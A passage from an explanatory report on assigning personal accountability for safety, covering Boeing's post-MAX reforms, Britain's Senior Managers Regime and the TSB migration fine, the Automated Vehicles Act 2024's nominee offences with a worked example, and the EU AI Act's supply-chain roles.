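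Protected disclosures by whistleblowers also led to a Senate investigation after the crashes. The investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, these tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Another response is to separate the people who judge safety from the managers who must meet deadlines. Boeing made its engineers and technical pilots report through the chief engineer instead of the business units. This could have made it easier for Forkner to raise the problem, though it would not have removed the company's interest in cheap training. The chief project engineer's failure to understand MCAS also shows that a senior engineer can approve unsafe work without any pressure from the sales department.

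An organisation can also keep a formal record of dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees who disagree with a decision can object in writing, and a manager must respond after a panel reviews the objection. The record protects the person who objects and makes the manager answerable for the decision. It is less useful to someone who, like Forkner, would be reporting their own mistake.

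Congress adopted several of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an airliner's flight controls without a command from the crew, as MCAS did. The FAA must approve the people who join a manufacturer's delegated unit. Before delegating approval of critical design features, it must also check assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act forbids supervisors from interfering with unit members' work and protects whistleblowers at aircraft manufacturers.

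The new duty of disclosure falls on the manufacturer. The Act does not require Boeing to name a person who must tell everyone affected about each software change, so the York group's method could still be useful here.

Congress also ordered an independent review, and a panel of experts reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with members of its delegated unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Boeing had given employees safer ways to raise concerns, but they were confused about which reporting system to use, and some doubted that their reports would stay anonymous.

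## Personal duties of senior managers in British banks: the TSB case

Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name an executive for each important part of the business, and regulators can fine that executive personally for careless supervision. Congress gave Boeing more freedom after the MAX crashes, letting it decide which employee must pass on news of a software change. Of the laws described so far, the British regime is the closest to the York proposal.

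The regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, concluded that senior bankers had avoided looking for problems because they knew they would not be punished for what they had not seen. Thompson would not accept this kind of ignorance as an excuse, but it often worked because regulators could rarely prove which executive had been in charge of what.

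### How a bank assigns responsibility

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they behave towards customers and in markets. A bank normally needs the regulators' approval before an executive takes up a senior post. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, signed by the executive, that sets out what they will be in charge of.

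The bank must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how it divides duties among its managers, who reports to whom, and which duties two managers share. The regulators publish a list of responsibilities that someone has to hold, and they expect the map to have no gaps.

Some employees below the senior managers could still do significant harm, such as those who approve trading algorithms for use. The bank has to certify every year that these employees are fit for their jobs, and the regulators do not vet them.

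A senior manager can be punished under the regulators' conduct rules or under a "duty of responsibility" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To show a breach of that duty, the regulator has to prove three things:

- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

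The statement and the map help prove the second point, so most disputes are likely to concern the third, usually known as "reasonable steps". According to the FCA's guidance, this depends on what the manager knew or should have known at the time, not on what became obvious later. Managers may delegate work, but they have to choose suitable people and supervise them.

### Why managers do not have to prove their own care

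Parliament originally wanted managers to carry the burden of proof. Under a 2013 Act, if a bank broke a rule, the manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps, which would have been hard to do without good records.

This provision never took effect. In 2015 the Treasury decided to extend the regime from banks to the rest of the financial industry. Most of the added firms were small, and the Treasury argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. Banks had also lobbied against the provision, and some lawyers doubted that it was compatible with the right to a fair trial. Parliament replaced the provision with the present duty in 2016. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said this changed the process but not the substance.

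The burden of proof is especially important to the diligence claim. A manager who kept few notes can now wait for the regulator to show what a reasonable person would have done differently. But a business charged under the Health and Safety at Work Act, or a self-driving firm relying on the due diligence defence in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, must itself prove that it took enough care.

### TSB's migration weekend

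The best-documented test of the regime is a failed computer project at TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. The software was conventional, but like many users of AI, TSB depended on a complex system that another company had built.

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. A year later the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, expecting to save money by moving it to a British version of Sabadell's platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build, test and run the new platform. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers and, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), had no experience of managing a large number of British subcontractors.

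The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes how TSB planned its migration backwards from the desired finishing date. TSB first chose 5 November 2017. When it abandoned that date in September, it acknowledged that the target had been "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". Nine days later, and almost a month before its board approved a new plan, it announced that it would migrate in early 2018.

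The new plan contained 15 testing principles meant to limit the risk, but it soon fell behind schedule too. In January 2018 TSB's risk team warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the principles.

The platform ran two data centres at the same time so that one could keep services going if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, which might have made a great difference, but a few weeks before the migration it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The IT department considered this a purely technical matter. It made the decision informally, outside the committee responsible for such choices, kept no record of it and did not escalate it.

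TSB moved most of its services over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, knowing that it would be practically impossible to reverse the move. The data arrived safely, but errors in how the two data centres were configured shut customers out of internet and mobile banking. Many phoned instead and overloaded the lines, and queues built up in branches where the computers were also slow. The FCA thinks the abandoned test would probably have revealed the configuration problem. The PRA says only that TSB lost a chance to find some of the errors.

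The disruption affected all 550 TSB branches and 1.9 million customers, more than a third of the bank's total. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The Bank of England announced in December 2022 that the two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

### A well-documented failure

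TSB had much of what the York group recommends. It had named an owner for each major risk and given every member of its executive committee written duties for the migration. Heads of department answered a grid of questions about readiness, with evidence stored in a shared online archive. Before giving its approval, the board received a 972-page memo containing a signed statement from each department that it was ready.

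Those statements were identical, apart from one extra paragraph in the IT department's. This suggests signing had become a formality, although each department had collected its own evidence for its answers.

In February 2018 TSB also changed who would confirm which of the planned performance tests had been done. This responsibility moved from the departments that would use the platform to the IT department, which had itself dropped a test. The FCA found no sign that anyone had explicitly told the board about the change.

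The York method could have helped TSB avoid another omission. TSB had drawn up a list of 22 risks by December 2016 and never changed it. None explicitly covered the possibility that SABIS would do its job badly. A team that applied the York guidewords "insufficient" and "late" to SABIS's main tasks would have had to consider this. The method would have been less likely to catch the decision about the data centres, because the people who made that decision did not think it concerned safety or risk.

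### Why the PRA fined Carlos Abarca

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration, and TSB's map made him accountable for carrying it out. He was also the named owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services, and was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620.

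The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) relies on a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The regulation at issue required banks to properly supervise work they outsourced, even to a company in the same group. In the PRA's view, Abarca had not done enough to ensure that TSB did so.

He was instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, and the PRA accepted that he had always intended to wait until the platform was ready. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery. The PRA used the written records he left to assess him.

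| What Abarca or his bank did | Why the PRA thought it insufficient |
|---|---|
| He helped write a report in October 2017 on faults in services already running on the new platform | He did not make sure that TSB then formally reassessed SABIS |
| He obtained a letter from SABIS on 5 April 2018 expressing confidence that the platform was ready | It was partly a statement of expectations, some tests were unfinished, and he did not ask for an updated letter |
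| SABIS told him that its critical suppliers had confirmed, or would soon confirm, that they were ready | He did not check whether SABIS had examined these confirmations critically, and most came with caveats |
| TSB's contracts followed the PRA's outsourcing rules | A good contract does not replace supervision |
| He signed a statement to the board that SABIS's confirmation "can be relied upon" | He gave no reasons, and the board papers did not include the letter |

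The timing of the suppliers' confirmations shows that they provided little assurance. SABIS asked for them on 4 April and had three of the four by the next day. The last arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up the option of staying on a copy of Lloyds' system.

Abarca had records only of what other people had promised. A stronger file would have contained the test results, a list of what remained unfinished, and an explanation of why he still thought it safe to proceed. Similarly, an AI developer's own measurements of bias in a dataset are much stronger evidence of care than a supplier's assurance that the dataset is free of it.

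Some facts count in Abarca's favour. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, before the board's final decision. The immediate causes of the disruption were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA did not show that better assurances would have exposed them. It found only that his failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption. Because he settled, no tribunal had to decide whether another chief information officer would have done more.

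The PRA did not include the undocumented decision about the data centres among the failings for which it fined him, although his department made that decision. The notices give no reason. It may have been hard to connect him personally with a choice that his staff never referred upwards. His fine was based on a letter and a signed statement, while no individual received a published fine for the data centre decision, which probably did more to cause the outage. An executive could conclude from this that it is safer to leave decisions undocumented. The PRA, however, told managers to record technical decisions, explain the risks to colleagues and consider whether the choice is really theirs to make.

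Abarca had also run SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015, and he had begun to design the migration while still at Sabadell. The PRA did not criticise this, and his knowledge of the supplier was presumably one reason to hire him. But TSB had chosen a former chief executive of the supplier to judge whether the supplier was ready, and his statement of responsibilities, though clear about his duties, did not make him independent.

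The PRA started from 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and took off 30% because he settled early, so he paid about a tenth of a year's income. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

This result is very different from those in Tempe and at Boeing. The person fined had real authority over the project, a large salary and a written description of his duties, and the PRA did not have to prove that he meant to deceive anyone. He was not a liability sink as a safety driver or clinician can be. But TSB's executive committee and board also had authority. They set the timetable and approved the migration, and no other TSB executive appears to have been fined.

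### Whether the regime changes conduct

Official evidence that the regime improved behaviour is mostly opinion. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed said that behaviour had improved because of it, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The regime's effect is also hard to isolate, because there is no group of similar banks outside it to compare against and banks changed in many other ways after the financial crisis.

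The government has now concluded that several of the legal requirements added costs without improving governance or conduct. It set out this view in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), after a consultation that received 58 responses. Firms with many certified employees complained of thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents regarded the certificate as a formality. A small minority said that certification spreads a sense of personal responsibility below the top level.

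The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government intends to remove certification and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the statute, which requires new legislation, and leave both to the regulators' rules. The reform would keep the basic principle of individual accountability, so it rejects some of the documents but not the practice of naming people. However, many respondents to the consultation were firms that bear the regime's costs, and a consultation can't measure how much misconduct the documents prevent.

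Sanctions have been rare. In 2018 the two regulators together fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He was fined for his own actions, whereas Abarca's case was about how he supervised others. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and 16 into other people covered by the regime. The law firm expected more fines within two years, but few of these investigations appear to have ended in a published penalty.

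Critics see the small number of fines as proof that the regime produces paperwork rather than accountability. Its defenders can answer that managers who fear a fine behave better, which would also lead to few fines, so the numbers fit both explanations. TSB's experience at least supports the complaint about defensive paperwork, since TSB had a 972-page memo and a set of identical statements but still misjudged its readiness.

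The PRA also saw a danger in concentrating knowledge in one person, and warned in its notice to TSB that dependence on a key individual can undermine a carefully designed system of checks. Naming a responsible manager helps when something goes wrong, but colleagues may conclude that the subject is no longer their concern. TSB's board relied on Abarca to vouch for SABIS and did not see the letter on which he based his statement.

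### Who answers for a bank's AI

Britain has no special law on AI in finance, so regulators rely on the existing regime. Addleshaw Goddard reports that they see no need for a senior manager dedicated to AI. Responsibility is likely to fall on the executive who runs a bank's operations and technology.

That executive may not know enough to do the job. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the regulators, took evidence from them in October 2025. Its *Oral evidence* (2025) cites a figure that only 34% of management felt they fully understood the AI models they used. If reasonable steps meant whatever managers typically do, widespread ignorance would lower the standard. The PRA's treatment of Abarca suggests that it would not, because the PRA expected him to question an assurance he could not verify from the letter alone.

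In January 2026 the committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI, and criticised them for a "wait and see" approach. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to its 2024 guidance on how the Senior Managers Regime applies to AI, and that the PRA had made AI one of its priorities for supervising banks in 2026.

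In July, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) links to the MPs' criticism. In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practices and areas for improvement drawn from its work with firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the collection does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

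In late November the FCA addressed AI agents, which can act for a customer or a firm. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. Firms and their executives therefore cannot blame the agent, but the reminder does not specify how much testing is enough.

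A bank that buys a model from an AI developer is in much the same position as TSB was with SABIS, because it depends on a supplier whose own suppliers it knows little about. By the PRA's reasoning in the Abarca decision, a contract and a letter of confidence would not be enough. The responsible executive would probably need test results for the bank's own use of the model, and would have to reassess the supplier after incidents. A new version of the model would be another good reason to reassess the supplier.

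Even a diligent executive may be unable to get this information from a much larger technology company. Britain has a separate scheme that lets regulators directly supervise the services of critical third parties, which are suppliers the financial system depends on. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies into the scheme by the end of 2026. The Treasury answered in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year.

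### Copying the regime for AI companies

Some proposals would make named people responsible within AI companies. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025. It would require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an "AI responsible officer", who would have to ensure that the business used AI safely and without unlawful discrimination. The bill has not become law.

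Parliament has applied a narrower version of the idea to internet companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who will answer the regulator's requests for information. If the company commits an offence by failing to comply, the manager may be guilty too if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. This liability covers the supply of information to Ofcom and does not make the manager responsible for every harm on the company's website.

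The banking regime would be harder to copy in full. A bank needs a licence, and the regulators can refuse to approve its managers or ban them from the industry. A company can train and sell an AI model in Britain without comparable approval. Many of the largest developers are also based abroad, where a British fine or ban would be harder to enforce against an executive.

A bigger obstacle is that the regime punishes managers for failing to prevent breaches of other rules. The PRA could judge Abarca's conduct against detailed rules on outsourcing, whereas Uber had hardly any specific rules to break in Arizona. If lawmakers copied the British regime for AI companies, naming a senior manager would achieve little unless they also specified what the company had to do.

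## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024: named roles and a due diligence defence

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every self-driving vehicle must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. The government can require that company to nominate a person who may go to prison if the company misleads the government about safety. The nominee has a defence if they can prove they were diligent, so the Act applies both of the York group's ideas, early allocation and documented care. The government had not brought the sections on individuals into force by mid-2026, so no court had interpreted them.

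### Who is responsible for the driving

The government can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A vehicle might pass for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets in snow, so each authorisation must specify where and when the vehicle may drive itself.

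The Act then divides responsibility between three roles:

- **The authorised self-driving entity** has to make sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test throughout its life. It is likely to be the manufacturer or the software developer, and must be reputable, competent and financially sound. A public register names it, and the authorisation takes effect only when it appears there.
- **The licensed operator** oversees journeys with no responsible person on board, such as those of a driverless taxi or an empty delivery van. It has to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity.
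- **The user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so, because the self-driving feature is on.

If a vehicle speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, regulators can fine the self-driving entity or order it to compensate other road users, unless the operator's failure wholly caused the infraction, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). Regulators need not show that the self-driving entity was careless, so records of diligence would mainly help it argue for a milder sanction.

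Under an earlier Act, from 2018, if an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people without their first having to identify who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally liable.

### The user-in-charge's protection

Under sections 46 to 52, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. This protection also covers the moments after they take over, if the vehicle has created a situation that a careful and competent driver could not have recovered from. It does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, so they must still be licensed, sober and awake.

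There are four exceptions:

- **Failing to take over.** The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", which gives the person a set time to take control. Once that time is up, they are responsible for the driving even if they have done nothing. They regain their protection if the offence results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with their inaction, as the rules require.
- **Parking.** The person is responsible if they choose to leave the vehicle where it is parked or stopped illegally.
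- **Tolls and charges.** The person is responsible if the vehicle uses a toll road or enters a charging zone without payment.
- **Tampering.** The person loses the protection if they deliberately interfere with the vehicle so that it drives itself outside its authorised limits, or know that someone else has done so.

The Act does not specify how long a transition demand must last, but a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds.

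In a criminal trial, the user-in-charge has to prove that the feature was on and that the time for taking over had not run out. The best evidence would be the vehicle's log, which may be held by a company that would prefer to show that the human was driving. In the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, the government said it was considering making companies keep basic log entries for 39 months. The proposal was meant to help with insurance claims, but a person facing prosecution would need the same entries.

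Safety drivers in trials do not get this protection, because it applies only in authorised vehicles that need no human monitoring. A safety driver like the one convicted after the Tempe crash would still be legally responsible for the driving.

### The rules for individuals, section by section

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, both in the safety case and in later reports. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission carried out the four-year review that led to the Act, and found that existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps. Sections 15 to 27 therefore concentrate on the information companies give regulators.

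Section 15 allows regulations to require each self-driving entity and operator to nominate an individual responsible for the information it gives the government. The individual must consent. The regulations must also specify when a nomination ends, for example when the person changes employer, so that nobody has to answer for information they did not control.

Sections 16 to 19 let the government issue a notice demanding information from a company or requiring it to send someone for interview. The notice can name a person or describe a group, such as the engineers who worked on pedestrian detection. It can cover anyone who does or did paid work for the company, even if they have no other connection with Britain.

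Under section 20, a person named in an interview notice commits an offence if they stay away or refuse to answer without a reasonable excuse, or if they knowingly or recklessly give a misleading answer. If the notice describes people only as part of a group, these offences do not apply to them, but the company must take all reasonable steps to send one of them.

In return, section 22 limits the use of what people say in these interviews. If an engineer admits that she skipped a test, prosecutors cannot use her statement against her in a trial for manslaughter or for carelessness under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

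This protection has large gaps. It does not apply in a trial for misleading regulators or withholding safety information from them, or if the engineer brings up the statement herself. It also does not stop prosecutors from using her words against a colleague, or stop her employer from dismissing her.

Section 24 contains the main offences. A company commits one if it gives the government false or misleading information that is relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Information is relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew the information was wrong, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys, hides or alters required information to keep the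 government from receiving an accurate version commits a separate offence.

| Section | Offence | Who can commit it | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Defying or misleading an official notice | The company and people named in the notice | 2 years |
| 20 | Destroying, hiding or altering information to defeat a notice | Anyone | 2 years |
| 24 | Giving misleading safety information or withholding required information | The company | 5 years |
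| 24 | Deliberately destroying, hiding or altering required safety information | Anyone | 5 years |
| 25 | Concealing a risk through a section 24 offence, where an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone | Whoever committed the section 24 offence | 14 years |
| 26 | Being the nominee when the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24 | The nominated individual | 2 or 5 years, as for the company's offence |
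| 27 | Consenting to or conniving in the company's offence under section 20 or 24 | A senior manager | 2 or 5 years, as for the company's offence |

Courts can impose a fine instead of prison or in addition to it. A company can only be fined.

Under section 27, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the company, or the relevant part of it, is run. Prosecutors have to prove that the manager consented to or connived in the offence. Neglect is not enough, although it can make a director guilty under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

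### A misleading test report

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis, and the rules require it to report all its tests of how well the software detects pedestrians at night. The software failed 2 of 1,000 test runs in dry weather (0.2%) and 18 of 200 in heavy rain (9%).

The head of testing deletes the rain results because he fears regulators will delay the launch. The company reports a failure rate of 0.2% for all weather conditions, and the nominee approves the report without looking at the raw data. The government authorises the taxis for use in all weather. Months later, one of them hits and kills a pedestrian in heavy rain.

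| Person | What they did | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Submitted the misleading report | Guilty under sections 24 and 25 unless it proves due diligence |
| Head of testing | Deleted results to mislead the government | Guilty under sections 24 and 25 |
| Nominee | Approved the report without checking it | Guilty under section 26 unless she proves her own diligence |
| Product director | Knew of the deletion and agreed to it | Guilty under section 27 if the company is guilty |
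| Chief executive | Knew nothing about it | No offence |
| Test engineer | Recorded all 1,200 runs accurately | No offence |

To secure a conviction under section 25, prosecutors must show that accurate results would have revealed a greater risk of this kind of crash. They do not have to show that the government would then have refused authorisation, or that the deletion caused the death. The accused can defend themselves by proving that, by the time of the crash, the offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk. This defence might succeed if the company had already corrected the report and restricted the taxis to dry weather. The rule spares prosecutors much of the difficulty that a patient would face in proving that biased training data caused a particular heart attack.

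It is less clear whether the nominee also faces the 14-year maximum. Section 26 makes her guilty of the company's offence under section 24, and section 25 applies to any "person" guilty of such an offence, which seems to include her. But the Department for Transport describes this form of the aggravated offence as one committed by the company.

### Why the company's defence does not protect the nominee

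The company in this example has a plausible defence. It could show that it trained its staff, wrote a sound procedure for reporting tests, and required the nominee to compare every report with the raw data. It could then argue that two individuals broke its rules.

A similar defence succeeded in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), where the supermarket chain was prosecuted for a misleading price. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because it had set up a proper system of supervision, and the mistake was made by a store manager who was too junior to count as the company itself.

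Under section 26, courts must ignore the company's defence when they consider the nominee's case. Without this rule, an acquittal like Tesco's would also clear a nominee who had skipped the check that the company relied on. The company's defence depends on its whole system and the nominee's on what she did herself, so either could succeed without the other. The Department for Transport later described individuals as liable if the organisation is found guilty, but under the wording of section 26 a nominee could be convicted even after her employer had proved its own diligence.

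No such rule applies to senior managers. If the company proves due diligence, nobody can be guilty under section 27.

The nominee also has to prove her defence, whereas prosecutors have to prove the case against a senior manager. Parliament abandoned a similar burden for senior bankers in 2016. One argument for placing the burden on the nominee is that she knows best what she checked. But she may have left the company before the trial, and the company may still hold the records of her checks.

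### The records a nominee would need

The Act does not define "all reasonable precautions" or "all due diligence". Courts have interpreted these phrases in consumer law, where relying on assurances from others may not be enough. In *Garrett v Boots* (1980), Boots had told its suppliers to comply with limits on lead in pencils, but lost because it had not tested a sample. By the same reasoning, an email from the head of testing promising that the results were complete would be a weak defence for the nominee.

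She would be much better protected if she had:

- a signed nomination stating when it began, when it ended and which information it covered
- proof that she had asked for enough staff, time and access to raw data, with the company's replies
- a list of everything the rules required the company to report, with a deadline and a named person for each item
- a copy of each report as submitted, the data behind it, and the reason for every test that the company left out
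- a record of the checks she made herself and of what she did about any discrepancy
- her questions and objections, the answers she received, and any decision by a manager to overrule her
- the corrections she sent to the government when new information came to light

In the taxi example, comparing the test plan with the report might have been enough. If the plan listed 1,200 runs and the report covered 1,000, the nominee could have asked about the other 200 without understanding how the software worked. If the head of testing had then shown her a convincing forged plan, a record of her question would be good evidence of diligence.

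These records would also improve safety, because most of them come from checks that could expose a dangerous omission. That is a better result for the York proposal than TSB's identical signed statements. But the nominee should have a right to consult the file after leaving the company, because Boeing's agreement with prosecutors showed how readily an employer can use its records against former staff.

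### Could the nominee become a liability sink?

The nominee could easily end up taking the blame for other people's decisions. The Act does not require her to be senior, to control the test team or to have the power to stop a misleading report. A company could nominate a compliance officer who sees only the finished document. The Act does require the nominee's consent, but this offers limited protection to someone who would lose a promotion by refusing.

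Section 27 also creates poor incentives for the nominee's superiors. A chief executive who never asks about the tests commits no offence under it, while the nominee has to prove she asked enough questions.

But her responsibility is narrower than a safety driver's, because it covers the information the company provides rather than every fault in the vehicle. She commits no offence under section 26 if the company honestly reports a weakness and the government authorises the vehicle anyway, and she has a defence if colleagues deceive her despite careful checks. She becomes a liability sink mainly when the company gives her the title without the means to do the job.

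Regulations could prevent much of this. The Department for Transport expects companies to nominate "a senior person", which would help. A company would also find it harder to blame a senior nominee, because a court might treat that person's failures as the company's own. The government could require companies to give the nominee direct access to test data and the right to refuse to submit a report.

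### What happens to the engineers

The Act applies to engineers who deliberately conceal safety information, but it does not make it an offence to design or test a self-driving system carelessly. An engineer who chose a poor test in good faith might instead be liable under older laws, such as section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act.

The Act also does not require companies to name the people below the nominee. The York group would want one person assigned to the rain tests and another to the decision about which results to report. The government may add such a requirement through regulations. Its call for evidence suggested that a self-driving entity might have to submit a documented safety management system that defines individual roles and the competence each one requires. This would be much closer to the York proposal than nominating one person.

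Engineers may find it easier to speak openly to the Act's accident inspectors, who will investigate incidents without assigning blame or liability. The Department for Transport plans to model them on Britain's air, rail and marine investigators, and to keep the inspectors' evidence from the regulators who issue sanctions. The department says it hopes to encourage a just culture.

However, the regulators will conduct their own investigations and can summon the same engineers for interview. The Act also has no section protecting whistleblowers, unlike the American law that followed the 737 MAX crashes. The test engineer could still rely on Britain's general whistleblowing law if she reported the missing results.

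### Australia's broader duty for executives

Australia has proposed making companies and their executives responsible for safety as well as for information. The company behind an automated driving system would have a general duty to keep it safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Its executives would have to exercise due diligence to ensure the company met this duty.

Australia's model workplace safety law already contains a similar duty and defines it. Company officers must take reasonable steps to keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the business, and provide suitable resources and procedures. They must also make sure the company receives and acts on information about incidents and risks, and verify that all this is happening. An officer can be convicted even if the company is not.

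A duty like this would put the chief executive in the taxi example at greater legal risk. Prosecutors could ask why the company had no reliable way to notice that 200 test results were missing, even if the chief executive knew nothing about the deletion. They could also prosecute if the company reported the rain results honestly but then ran the taxis in heavy rain without reasonable precautions. The British nominee would have committed no offence in that case, because the information was accurate.

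The Australian approach makes it harder for a company to concentrate liability in one person, since every executive has to pay attention to safety. But a duty shared by all executives may leave it unclear who should have checked a particular report. The British nominee has a more specific task, so it is easier to know what records she needs. A law could combine the two approaches by naming someone for each important task and requiring executives to verify that those people have enough time, information and authority.

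Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises the country's transport ministers, developed the proposal. The federal government consulted on the details in 2024 and aimed to have the law in place in 2026, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of 2025.

### What is in force in Britain

The government is bringing the British Act into force in stages. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) report in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that only its general provisions took effect when it became law in May 2024. Two sections took effect on 1 January 2026, extending the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and supplying unsuitable parts to include software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

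Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May 2026, along with regulations setting out how it works, as Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Companies can use these permits for trials and for driverless services. A permit is separate from the authorisation that transfers responsibility for the driving to a self-driving entity.

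None of these steps brought the user-in-charge's protection or the offences in sections 20 to 27 into force. The government also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles.

In the call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the government asked how authorisation, licensing, investigations and sanctions should work, including whether the maximum fine for a company should depend on its turnover. The call contained no firm proposals, and the government said it would consult on the details of authorisation later.

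The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft safety principles. Self-driving vehicles would have to match careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk. The principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, instead of setting a maximum number of crashes. The government argued that early British trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met a numerical target.

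In September, the industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). However, while a nominee can infer from the broad principles that results in heavy rain matter, the principles do not specify how many tests a careful company should run or what failure rate it should accept.

Draft United Nations rules on automated driving could fill some of these gaps. They would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and a structured safety case, and to let authorities evaluate their test methods. In June 2026, the British government expected these rules to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted them. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*, the government aims to implement the Act during 2027, so the first authorisations are unlikely before then.

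## Dividing duties between companies: the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework for AI agents

Most companies that use AI buy it from another company, which may itself depend on several suppliers. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, therefore assigns safety duties according to a company's place in the supply chain. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

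The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delays.

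### One hiring tool, four roles

Suppose a Canadian company uses a language model from an American supplier to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An Irish company brings the tool to the EU market, a German company resells it, and a Dutch supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview.

| Role | Company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Canadian developer | Manage risks, examine the training data for bias, write documentation and instructions, assess the tool against the Act, and monitor it after the sale |
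| Importer | Irish company | Check that the provider has done the assessment and prepared the documents |
| Distributor | German reseller | Check that the tool carries the CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules) and comes with instructions |
| Deployer | Dutch supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, appoint people to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs |

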